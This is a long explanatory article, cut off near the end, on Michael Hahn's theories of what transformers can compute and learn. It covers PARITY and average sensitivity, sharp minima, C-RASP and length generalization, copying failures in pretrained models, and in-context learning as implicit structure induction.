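# What Michael Hahn's theory implies about how language models acquire capabilities

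## What transformers can represent and what they learn easily

Michael Hahn, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, studies what transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can compute and what they learn from data. His work, most of it co-authored, has implications for how language models acquire capabilities, but it consists of several theories with different assumptions.

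A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a signal for the token's position, and passes all the vectors in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input does not get more sequential steps of computation.

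Training sets the parameters, the numbers that define these operations, by gradient descent. A program repeatedly measures the model's error on examples (the loss) and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In-context learning means performing a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the parameters. Chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

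Theorists distinguish a model's expressivity, the functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters, from its learnability, the functions it learns in practice and computes correctly on unseen inputs. The gap between them is clear in PARITY, the toy task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. For example, 1011 contains three, so the answer is odd. A machine with two states can solve PARITY by switching state each time it reads a 1. Evaluating stacked negations in logic is the same problem, because the formula's value depends on whether the number of negations is even or odd.

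### The shrinking influence of a single token

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019; journal version 2020), Hahn proved the first limits on what attention alone can compute, using two mathematical models of attention.

Under hard attention, each attention head copies the vector from the one position with the highest score. Hahn showed that one can fix a small share of the input bits so that they receive the highest scores in the first layer, which leaves each head there able to depend on only a handful of positions. Repeating this for each layer leaves most of the bits free, but the output depends on only a bounded number of them, however long the string. PARITY depends on every free bit, so no hard-attention transformer can compute it for all input lengths. The argument doesn't rule out checking whether a string contains only ones, because a single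 zero is enough to determine the answer.

Practical transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. Hahn proved a weaker result for these models. Changing one of *n* input tokens changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by *n*. This is because attention takes an average to which each token contributes about 1/*n* when attention scores are bounded, and the later operations are smooth enough to limit how much they magnify the difference. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but if the strings are long, the transformer gives them almost the same output, and its confidence falls to chance level. The proof doesn't rule out a transformer that is always right by a tiny margin. Hahn noted that ruling this out would require solving a major open problem in computational complexity.

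The same paper found similar results for nested brackets. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) qualified those results by showing that if the nesting never exceeds a fixed depth, even a hard-attention transformer can recognize correct bracketing with one more layer than that depth.

Chiang and Cholak (2022) responded to Hahn's result on PARITY in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* by building a two-layer transformer by hand. Its first layer averages over the whole string to get *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of ones and *n* is the string's length. The feedforward network then marks position *k*, and the second layer tests whether that position is even or odd. The transformer had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits. But when *n* is even, the size of its final score shrinks as 1/*n*², so the probability it assigns to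 the right answer approaches one half, as Hahn's bound requires.

Layer normalization, a standard component, fixes this. It subtracts the mean from each vector and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε set to zero, layer normalization can magnify small differences between vectors without limit, so Chiang and Cholak could make the answer as confident as they liked at any length. Software in practical use keeps ε above zero, and Hahn's bound then still holds. When they trained a transformer of the same shape on PARITY, it did not learn the task under any of the settings they tried. They also varied the parameter responsible for *k*/*n* in their own solution, and the loss oscillated so rapidly around the parameter's correct value that gradient descent would have had little chance of settling there.

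Later constructions have removed most of the artificial features. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that one layer cannot compute PARITY, which makes two the minimum. They also gave a four-layer transformer that computes it with soft attention and no layer normalization, even when each position receives information only from earlier ones. They count PARITY as computed if the right answer has the highest probability, by however small a margin. Even with this weak requirement, the result means that limited expressivity can no longer explain why transformers fail to learn PARITY in training.

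### Average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, looked for the explanation in a quantity from theoretical computer science. The average sensitivity of a function *f* on strings of *n* bits is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}s(x,f),\qquad s(x,f)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\right|^2 .$$

The outer sum runs over all 2ⁿ strings *x*, with each bit written as −1 or +1, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is *x* with its *i*-th bit flipped. If the output is also −1 or +1, each flip that changes it contributes 1, so *s*(*x*, *f*) counts the bits whose flipping changes the output. The formula averages this count over all strings.

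| Function | Output | Average sensitivity for 3 bits | Growth with length *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | whether the number of ones is even or odd | 3 | *n* |
| MAJORITY | whether ones outnumber zeros | 1.5 | about √*n* |
| FIRST | the first bit | 1 | constant |
| MEAN | the average of the bits | 1/3 | 1/*n* |

With three bits, any flip changes PARITY, so each of the eight strings scores 3. For MAJORITY, 000 and 111 score 0 because no single flip changes the result. The other six strings each score 2 because flipping either of the two matching bits changes the result, so the average over all eight is 12/8. FIRST depends on only one bit, so every string scores 1. Flipping a bit changes MEAN by 2/3, so each bit contributes a quarter of the squared change, ¼ × 4/9 = 1/9, and the three bits together contribute 1/3.

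Transformers learn MAJORITY and FIRST well in practice. The last column shows that the sensitivity of these functions falls relative to string length as strings grow, while PARITY's stays at the maximum.

### Why sensitive functions sit in sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin's argument begins with the price of sensitivity. Attention dilutes each bit, so a transformer whose output responds to every bit must amplify small differences somewhere. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization. Hahn and Rofin define the blowup on a string as the product, over the layers, of the largest magnification that layer normalization applies in each layer (plus one, for technical reasons). They prove that

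$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\right]\;\geq\;\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n},$$

where *C* rises steeply with the size of the weights, *H* is the number of attention heads per layer, and 𝔼 denotes the average over all strings. For PARITY the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √*n*, so with fixed weights the blowup must increase without limit as strings get longer. For the other three functions the right-hand side stays bounded and the inequality demands nothing.

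A large blowup is fragile because layer normalization magnifies strongly only when a vector's entries are nearly equal, which makes the variance in the denominator close to zero. A vector in a real model has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a small random change to the parameters will almost certainly make them less equal. The magnification then collapses, along with the sensitivity that depended on it.

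The measure of this fragility is sharpness, or how much a network's outputs change when its parameters shift slightly. Write *T*_θ for the transformer with parameters θ, and Δ for a change of size ρ in a random direction. Sharpness at length *n* is the average squared change in the output:

$$S_{\rho,n}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_{\theta}(x)\right)^2 .$$

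Theorem 6, the paper's main result, gives a lower bound:

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,S_{\rho,n}(T)\;\geq\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{2n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

On the left, the length *n* goes to infinity first, with the size ρ of the parameter change held fixed, and then ρ shrinks to zero. This order means that however small the change, it does damage on some sufficiently long strings. On the right, as_*n*/2*n* is half the ratio of the average sensitivity to its maximum; the 2 disappears if every output is exactly −1 or +1. The last term is a correction, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the width, or the number of entries in each vector. It falls exponentially as *d* grows, so it is negligible for wide networks. The theorem requires outputs between −1 and 1 and a width above 12*L*. LLaMA 7B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, easily meets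 the width condition.

For PARITY the bound is nearly 1, which is the squared error of a model that outputs zero for every string. An arbitrarily small change to the parameters of a perfect PARITY transformer is therefore enough to make it useless on sufficiently long inputs. A correct solution is isolated in a sharp minimum of the loss, surrounded by functions of much lower sensitivity. Chiang and Cholak had seen this fragility in one parameter of one construction, but on this account it is unavoidable for every transformer that computes PARITY. For MAJORITY the ratio √*n*/*n* goes to zero, and for FIRST and MEAN the ratio goes to zero even faster, so the theorem doesn't imply a sharp minimum for these functions.

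### What the experiments found

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on all four functions at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starting points for each function and length. They estimated sharpness by adding small random noise to the trained parameters. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, while for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They discarded runs that had not converged, so the figures describe solutions that training reached. Training can therefore find PARITY on short strings of a fixed length, and the theory concerns a difficulty that increases with string length.

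They also tracked training on PARITY at length 25, averaging over 39 converged runs. Someone watching only the loss would have seen the ability appear suddenly, when the loss fell to zero. At that moment sharpness shot up and the blowup rose slightly but abruptly. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, then shrank the weights while the blowup grew exponentially, which is the trade-off the inequality predicts. Sharpness fell somewhat with further training but levelled off well above zero.

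Hahn and Rofin also tested what transformers infer when the training examples fit more than one function. They drew random functions on the 1,024 ten-bit strings and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 labelled examples. Each trained model then labelled all 1,024 strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger with fewer examples. New transformers trained to match the learned functions also ended up in flatter minima than ones trained to match the true functions. The bias toward low sensitivity therefore affects how transformers label strings they have not seen, as well as how fast they learn.

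### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update an internal state. They can store the parity so far and flip it at each 1, so changing a single bit changes the final state, however long the string is. In earlier experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite, recurrent networks fit PARITY easily and stayed accurate on longer strings. The difficulty therefore comes from the transformer architecture rather than from PARITY itself. Hahn and Rofin speculate that it affects any differentiable system that computes in parallel with bounded depth. A transformer avoids the difficulty by writing out intermediate steps, because each step then depends on only a few tokens.

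The contrast is less clear for sensitive functions in general. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) trained LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, on random functions of chosen sensitivity over 7, 10 and 15 bits. The networks learned the low-sensitivity functions quickly, but after 100,000 training steps they approximated the high-sensitivity ones little better than chance. PARITY is probably easier for them because a network with a running memory can compute it by switching between two states, while a random function of the same sensitivity has no such shortcut.

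### From bit strings to language

That paper also extends sensitivity from bits to words. Flipping a bit has no direct equivalent in a sentence, where most substitutions produce nonsense and changing the meaning may require replacing a whole phrase. Hahn and his co-authors therefore used block sensitivity, which counts the separate chunks of an input where a change to that chunk alone could alter the correct label, and gives more weight to likely replacements. They generated plausible replacements with one language model, XLNet, and labelled the results with another, RoBERTa.

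The film review "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93, since its praise is redundant and the models found only one chunk whose replacement changes whether the review is positive or negative. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, and the models found three such chunks in it.

Across 15 language tasks, simple text classification had low block sensitivity, mostly under 3 per input. Averages were highest for three tasks that require reasoning or close comparison: judging whether one text follows from another, detecting paraphrases, and working out what a pronoun refers to. For two of the tasks, estimates from human labels closely matched those from models (correlations of 0.85 and 0.91), so the high scores were not just a result of brittle models. In sentiment classification and similar tasks, sensitivity levelled off after the first few words, but in the harder tasks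 it kept rising with text length.

It is unclear how far this constrains modern systems. On more sensitive tasks, a classifier that averages word vectors and an LSTM without pretraining both improved less over a trivial baseline (correlations of −0.71 and −0.82). For RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, the correlation across tasks was close to zero (−0.05), although within sentiment analysis it made more errors on more sensitive sentences. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies representations from which a low-sensitivity readout can extract the answer. If so, a task that is highly sensitive to changes in the input words may be less sensitive to changes in the model's learned representations.

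### Limits and later work

Hahn and Rofin list several limits of their theory. It is asymptotic, so it does not give the input length at which difficulties begin. It covers encoders, in which every position attends to every other, whereas most large language models are decoders, in which positions attend only backwards. It treats functions with a single output. It also describes the shape of the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it, so the claim that gradient descent misses a minimum because it is sharp depends on experiments.

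Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, including Hahn and Anej Svete, extended the work on the expressivity gap in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026). They counted the strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. PARITY has none. They proved that, with ε = 0 in layer normalization, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has at least *N* to the power (*D* − 1)/(2*L*) − 5 such strings once inputs are long enough, where *N* is the input length, *D* the width and *L* the number of layers. The parameter settings that compute PARITY at all lengths therefore have zero volume in parameter space, and a random starting point will miss them. This is a bias of the architecture, since a Boolean function drawn at random has such a string only about 63% of the time.

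However, FIRST has no such strings either, so the theorem's negative result applies equally to it, even though transformers reliably learn FIRST at moderate lengths in the same paper's experiments. The theorem is asymptotic, and by a rough calculation, its guarantee cannot hold for a transformer with width 4,096 and 32 layers until *N* passes about 500, because at shorter lengths it would require more strings than exist. Average sensitivity, which is very different for FIRST and PARITY, remains the better guide to what transformers learn in training at ordinary lengths.

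In October 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) independently compared seven theories with the performance of small decoders trained on inputs of size 8 to 256. On PARITY the transformers failed to fit even their training examples, which suggests an obstacle in optimization, consistent with Hahn and Rofin's account, and extends the finding beyond encoders. The sensitivity theory applied to nine of the 19 tasks and matched the outcome on six. The three it missed were adding binary numbers and two tasks that look up several listed positions and combine the values. Their sensitivity is low enough that the theory did not predict difficulty, but the transformers failed to learn them. Low sensitivity therefore does not guarantee success, though high sensitivity is still a good reason to expect difficulty. C-RASP, a small formal language of counting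 and comparison operations, matched the outcome on 16 of the 19 tasks.

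## Whether abilities extend to longer inputs, and what scale changes

The sensitivity theory explains why some functions become harder to learn as strings get longer. C-RASP, which matched more of the outcomes in Altabaa and colleagues' comparison, instead concerns failures of length generalization, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. For example, a transformer may learn a task perfectly on inputs of up to 50 tokens and then get it wrong at 100. Such a model has probably learned a shortcut that works at the training lengths, not the rule behind the task.

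### An idealized learner

Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to inputs longer than those they were trained on when the task has a short program in RASP-L, a language modelled on the operations of a transformer. RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no such program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), with Hahn as lead senior author, proved a formal version of the idea in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*.

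The theory's learner is a mathematical procedure, not gradient descent. For each length *n*, it picks from all transformers that can read up to *n* tokens and give the right answer on every input up to length *n*/2, choosing one with the lowest, or very nearly the lowest, complexity score. The score adds up, among other things, the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly attention links distant tokens based on position alone.

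The theorem applies when a single algorithm solves the task at every length and uses position only through local operations, which look back a fixed distance, and periodic operations, which check a position's remainder after division by a fixed number. Once *n* is large enough, the transformer that the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length *n*, although the learner checked it only up to *n*/2. In the proof, bounded complexity leaves finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rejects it once *n*/2 reaches that input's length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

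C-RASP makes it practical to check whether such an algorithm exists. A program can test which token stands at a position, combine tests with "and" and "not", count the positions so far that pass a test, and add, subtract or compare counts. C-RASP[pos] adds local and periodic operations. Huang and colleagues proved that the guarantee covers every task with a C-RASP[pos] program. The program for MAJORITY has three lines:

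1. At each position, count the ones so far.
2. Count the zeros so far.
3. Check whether there are at least as many ones as zeros.

The result at the last position is the answer (a tie counts as a majority here). A transformer can run this program by attending equally to every position, which gives the shares of ones and zeros. Comparing shares gives the same result as comparing counts, so the method works at any length.

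PARITY has no C-RASP[pos] program. On strings of one repeated symbol, a program without positional operations gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings, so it cannot distinguish even lengths from odd ones. Periodic operations can distinguish them, but they don't help with PARITY if long, evenly spaced runs of zeros separate the ones. Every 1 then has the same surroundings and its position has the same remainder when divided by the period, so the program can only count the ones, as it would without positional operations. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin's finding that PARITY has only sharp minima.

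C-RASP also cannot express some tasks that would count as easy under the sensitivity theory. In a simplified version of the FlipFlop task, the model must determine whether the most recent meaningful symbol was a *b*, ignoring any filler after it. In a random string, that symbol is usually near the end, so changing most of the other symbols doesn't affect the answer. Yet no C-RASP[pos] program can do the task, roughly because counting cannot identify the last item of a kind when it may be any distance back.

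### Tests of the prediction

Huang and colleagues trained small transformer decoders on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They used the middle range to choose model sizes and settings, so only results on the longest range measure length generalization. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right at every step. The tests included 17 regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The team found C-RASP[pos] programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers length-generalized only on the 13 languages with programs. Results on eight algorithmic tasks, including MAJORITY, PARITY and two forms of copying, also matched the prediction. Older measures of complexity predicted the results less well. For example, dot-depth, a standard ranking of such languages,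 is 12 for one language on which the transformers succeeded and 2 for one on which they failed.

The theorem implies that the learner, at least in its idealized form, will succeed on longer inputs when C-RASP can express the task. The evidence that it fails on other tasks is mainly experimental. Huang and colleagues did prove that when no suitable algorithm exists, the learner keeps failing if test inputs grow fast enough relative to training inputs, but they did not prove that it fails at twice the training length. They also left open whether C-RASP[pos] captures every algorithm that the guarantee covers.

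Finding a program, or proving that none exists, can take ingenuity. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, including Hahn, 2026) gives a procedure that determines, for any regular language, whether such a program exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, which is roughly the set of different effects that strings can have on the state of a machine that recognizes the language. The researchers also trained decoders on 125 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after those lengths on the others.

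A small difference between two languages can determine whether transformers length-generalize. One language consists of strings built from the blocks *ab* and *aabb*, another of strings built from *ab* and *bbaa*. Their machines look much alike, but transformers length-generalize on only one of the two. The main curves in the paper show the best successful run for each language. This makes the successes look better than typical runs would, but it also means that unlucky runs alone don't explain the failures.

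### Copying and induction heads

Copying has a C-RASP[pos] program when no token repeats, but not when tokens can repeat. In "a b c", each token occurs once, so the token just written determines the next one. In "a b a c", the token a does not determine the next one, because b follows its first occurrence and c follows its second.

Transformers often copy with an induction head, an attention head that looks up which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A head in an earlier layer first records the preceding token at each position. In "a b c", the position of b stores a as its preceding token. When the model has just output a, the induction head finds that position and copies b to the output. A C-RASP[pos] program can do the same with a local operation that reads the preceding token and a count that checks whether a given pair has occurred. The method extends to longer inputs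 because it doesn't depend on the distance to the match.

In "a b a c", b and c both follow a, so the head cannot choose between them by matching on the preceding token. Matching on two tokens would solve this example, since "b a" occurs only once. But a longer string can repeat a stretch of any fixed length, so no fixed number of tokens is always enough. The model could instead keep its place by looking back a distance equal to the input's length. But that distance changes with the input, and training on short strings does not determine the attention needed at longer distances.

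Huang and colleagues proved the general limit by dividing an input into two halves of *N* tokens. If an algorithm uses position only locally and periodically, its attention can do little more than average over a fixed number of groups of tokens. The information passed from the first half to the second then fits into a message of *C* log *N* bits, where *C* is a constant that depends on the algorithm. Copying 1,000 random bits requires a message of 1,000 bits, while log₂ 1,000 is only about 10. Whatever the value of *C*, the message is too short once *N* is large enough. The same argument rules out adding long numbers, a task whose difficulty the sensitivity theory did not predict.

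### What pretraining changes

These results come from small models trained on one task at a time. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a project that Hahn supervised, investigated whether pretraining on large amounts of text removes the limits. The team tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, using 1,500 strings of letters and digits at each of five lengths from 10 to 50. In the retrieval tasks, the model had to return the token just left or right of a query token in the string, and in the copying tasks it had to reproduce the string forwards or backwards. The team also fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, an older model, on each task with lengths of up to 100 and tested it on lengths from 101 to 200.

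| Task | C-RASP[pos] program? | Llama and Qwen, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to a token that occurs once | yes | fairly good to the right, worse to the left | perfect |
| Retrieve next to a token's first occurrence | yes | weak | perfect |
| Retrieve next to a token's last occurrence | no | weak | accuracy drops |
| Copy a string without repeats | yes | good forwards, worse backwards | perfect |
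| Copy a string with repeats | no | near-perfect forwards, worse backwards | accuracy drops |

Before fine-tuning, every model did better on the rightward or forward version of a task than on its mirror image. C-RASP does not explain this difference, because it always gives both versions the same status. The difference comes from the attention heads that form during pretraining. Backward tasks need an anti-induction head, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token before it. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads, forward copying broke down and backward copying hardly changed, while disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. They suggest that induction heads are stronger because they are useful more often in ordinary text. Fine-tuning largely removed the performance gap.

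Two other results fit the theory poorly. The models copied short strings with repeats almost perfectly, although no C-RASP[pos] program can do this at all lengths. They were also weak at finding a token's first occurrence, although a C-RASP[pos] program for that exists. The copying result is still compatible with the theory, since 50 tokens is probably well within the range that pretraining covers. The retrieval result shows that the existence of a program does not reliably predict whether a pretrained model can do a task when prompted. The architecture was not the obstacle, because GPT-2 performed the retrieval task perfectly at untrained lengths after fine-tuning.

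To test whether repetition causes errors in longer text, the team had the models copy 500-token paragraphs of nonsense Latin with shuffled and duplicated words. A token counted as ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. Copying errors began almost exclusively at ambiguous tokens, though on average only about 32 of the 72 distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous. Ambiguous tokens recur, so they make up more of the text than that share suggests, but this alone would hardly explain why nearly every error began at one. With the same prompts, the models copied passages of similar length from recent research papers without a mistake. Ordinary prose is also full of ambiguous tokens such as "the", so ambiguity seems to cause errors mainly when meaning doesn't help predict the next token. The team did not measure exact accuracy and analysed only copies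 of roughly the right length, so the test shows where errors start but not how often they occur.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 results match the theory in every row of the table. Training loss reached zero on all tasks, so where accuracy dropped, the model had learned the task but failed to extend it to longer inputs.

### The argument about scale

Veitsman and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining cannot rewrite the architecture's basic biases. Together with the theorems of Huang and colleagues, their case against scale as a remedy has four premises:

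1. A larger model is still a transformer with a fixed number of layers, trained on inputs of limited length.
2. Some tasks, such as copying strings with repeats, have no algorithm that works at every length and uses position only locally and periodically.
3. Training favours algorithms of that kind, and where none exists it finds a solution that works only over a limited range.
4. More parameters, and more text of the same lengths, do not change what training favours.

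If all four hold, scaling up a model can extend the range of lengths at which it copies correctly, but cannot produce a method that works at every length.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is a theorem that holds for any finite number of layers and heads, so it also applies to bigger models. The third is an assumption about gradient descent. Huang and colleagues support it by showing that standard random initialization limits position-based attention between distant tokens in wide models, but most of the evidence for it is experimental.

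Evidence on the fourth is mixed. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Nogueira and colleagues with models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters. After training on 15-digit additions, none could add 20-digit numbers, which supports the claim that size does not help. But training on 30-digit additions was enough for models to succeed at 60 digits. According to Huang and colleagues' proof, addition has no suitable algorithm, yet models can still succeed at twice the training length. Longer training examples can therefore help where a larger model does not.

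### How long training inputs must be

One objection is that the guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies from some training length onward but doesn't specify that length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that if the length is impractically large, experimenters will see only failure even though the theorem is true. They found bounds for simple cases, such as one-layer C-RASP programs, where the required length grows at most with the square of the program's numerical precision. They also proved that a class of programs has a computable bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class give the same output on every input.

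Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues used this link to prove that, for C-RASP in general, no computable function of program size bounds the training length needed, even when programs nest their counts only two deep. They converted polynomial equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs that accept some string only if the equations have a solution. No algorithm can decide whether such equations are solvable, so none can decide whether two C-RASP programs agree.

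The guarantees are better for programs in a restricted fragment called C-RASP₊, which can add counts and compare the total with a constant but cannot subtract one count from another. This fragment is equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision, and the same paper proved that training lengths exponential in the program's size are enough and sometimes necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the bound becomes polynomial if strings are measured in compressed form, with "a, 1,000 times" in place of 1,000 copies of a. The sufficient number of training examples then falls from doubly exponential to exponential in the program's size.

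This result may explain why transformers fail to length-generalize on PARITY even when a string may contain at most, say, 50 ones. This bounded version has a C-RASP program, which lists the even numbers up to 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to the program's length, which grows in proportion to the maximum number of ones, so training may need exponentially many examples. Checking whether a string has more than 50 ones takes a much shorter program, and transformers length-generalize on that task almost perfectly. The explanation is tentative because an upper bound on the number of examples needed does not prove that training needs that many.

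The objection therefore weakens the theory's predictions of success more than its predictions of failure. Having a C-RASP program for a task doesn't guarantee success at practical lengths unless the program is also short. The guarantee also assumes a fixed vocabulary and an idealized learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension that relaxes the vocabulary assumption but still assumes an idealized learner.

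### Long contexts and current models

Veitsman and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether length generalization matters in practice once the training context is long enough that few inputs exceed it. But a long context helps only if the training text contains long examples of the task itself, and long, patternless strings to copy are rare in ordinary text.

Recent tests suggest that the gap is real, and they extend the evidence beyond small or older open models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested frontier models on strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,096 tokens long, far below the limits of their context windows. Every model's accuracy fell as the strings got longer. The paper also tested strings made by repeating a short pattern and randomly flipping some of the symbols. Models copied these strings less accurately when fewer symbols were flipped,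 which left more repeated stretches. More regular strings would be easier for a person to copy but harder for a model that copies by matching recent tokens.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found an extreme form of the same contrast, in which frontier models accurately copied random strings but failed on repetitive ones. Given 300 copies of a single character, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, stopped too early in another, and returned nothing in a third. C-RASP does not directly explain this failure, because a C-RASP program can copy such a string by counting the input characters and stopping when the output has as many. The models therefore seem to fail because of the copying method they learned. Training on this task might fix that, as fine-tuning did for first-occurrence retrieval in GPT-2.

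None of these tests compares a model's performance with the lengths it saw in training, which developers rarely publish. The tests therefore show that frontier models still fail at ordinary lengths, but not whether the failures begin where the training range ends. Models can avoid the problem by writing code, since a single line can copy a string of any length exactly. In Veitsman and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-tuned models wrote such code for both copying and retrieval unless the prompt told them not to.

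## How new abilities can arise from predicting text

Large language models can pick up a task they were not trained on from a few examples in the prompt. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) asked why training on next-token prediction should produce this ability. They argue that ordinary text applies the same operations repeatedly to different objects, and that a good predictor must infer which operations produced the text so far. It can infer the structure of a prompt full of examples in the same way.

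### The simplest process behind a prompt

Hahn and Goyal model text with a formal grammar. The grammar generates a document by drawing a random tree of operations and turning it into a string. Operations can pass objects to one another, so one can pick a country and another can name its capital. The grammar can also repeat part of a tree for different objects, as a writer does in a list. The description length of a task is the number of nodes in the tree that computes it. Naming a capital takes two nodes in their example. A tree's probability can fall as the number of nodes grows, but no faster than exponentially.

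The prompt "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Kenya Nairobi, Peru" could have come from someone stringing names together at random, or from a loop that went through different countries and named each one's capital. To compare the two explanations, suppose that random text chooses among 1,000 equally likely names, so any given pair has a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that only one text in a billion contains the loop, but that the loop picks only the country, from about 200, because the country determines the capital.

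| Examples seen | Probability if random | Probability if from the loop | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | random, by 200,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | random, by 40 to 1 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁶ | loop, by 125 to 1 |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁴ | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁹ | loop, by 625,000 to 1 |

After three examples, a predictor that weights each explanation by its probability will expect "Lima". Other structured explanations also fit the prompt. One that alternates between largest cities and capitals has a longer description, so it starts with a lower probability. "Largest city" may be as short a description as "capital", and only an example such as "Australia Canberra" would distinguish them.

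### A bound on the number of errors

Theorem 1 applies to an ideal predictor, which knows the exact probabilities of text from the grammar. The predictor answers *n* queries in turn, and each prompt contains all the earlier inputs with their correct answers. Averaged over random sequences of distinct inputs,

$$\text{total errors over } n \text{ queries}\;\leq\;C\,(R_n+D).$$

*D* is the task's description length. *R*ₙ is the iteration complexity, roughly the number of extra nodes that the grammar needs to apply an operation to *n* different objects instead of one. A grammar with a suitable loop needs one extra node however large *n* is, so *R*ₙ = 1. A plain context-free grammar cannot pass objects between branches, so its iteration complexity is infinite for more than one object, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. The constant *C* depends on the grammar, the separator between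 examples and the average document length, but not on the task, the number of objects or *n*.

The proof adds up the predictor's surprise at the prompt. In the invented example, a prior probability of one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits of surprise. The loop predicts every capital with certainty, so the predictor's total surprise at the capitals is at most about 30 bits on average. Whenever its top answer is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit. The predictor therefore makes at most about 30 errors on average, however long the list, so its error rate is at most 50% over 60 countries and 20% over 150. These limits are loose, since the loop is already ahead in the table after three examples. But if *R*ₙ grew in proportion to *n*, so would the limit on errors, and the error rate would not have to fall.

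The theory predicts that tasks with longer descriptions need more examples. It also predicts that models learn faster from natural prompts than from unnatural ones, such as a list that labels volleyball as an animal and onions as a sport, although enough examples can override the usual associations.

### Why the intermediate step must come first

Suppose the task is to give the first letter of a country's capital. A direct prompt contains pairs such as "France P", and the error bound depends on the description length of the whole two-step function. For a chain-of-thought prompt, which contains "France Paris P", Theorem 2 bounds the errors on each step by a constant times *R*ₙ plus the description length of that step's function alone. The guarantee averages over all possible choices of the other function, so it does not cover every pair of functions.

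Writing the intermediate step after the answer, as in "France P Paris", gives no such guarantee. The predictor must produce P before Paris appears in the text, so it has to solve the two-step task in a single prediction.

The proved advantage of an intermediate step is modest. If the two steps fail on different inputs, their errors add up and the bound is of the same order as for direct prompting. More typically, both steps fail on short prompts and succeed on long ones, so the total is close to the larger of the two error counts. For two steps of similar complexity, this would roughly halve the errors. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why an intermediate step made an otherwise impossible task easy in some of Hahn and Goyal's experiments.

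### Fixed concepts or new combinations

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already described in-context learning as inferring what kind of text a prompt is. In their model, each document comes from one hidden concept, such as biography, which determines which words tend to follow which. They proved that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, if each example gives enough evidence about the concept to outweigh the unnatural transitions between examples.

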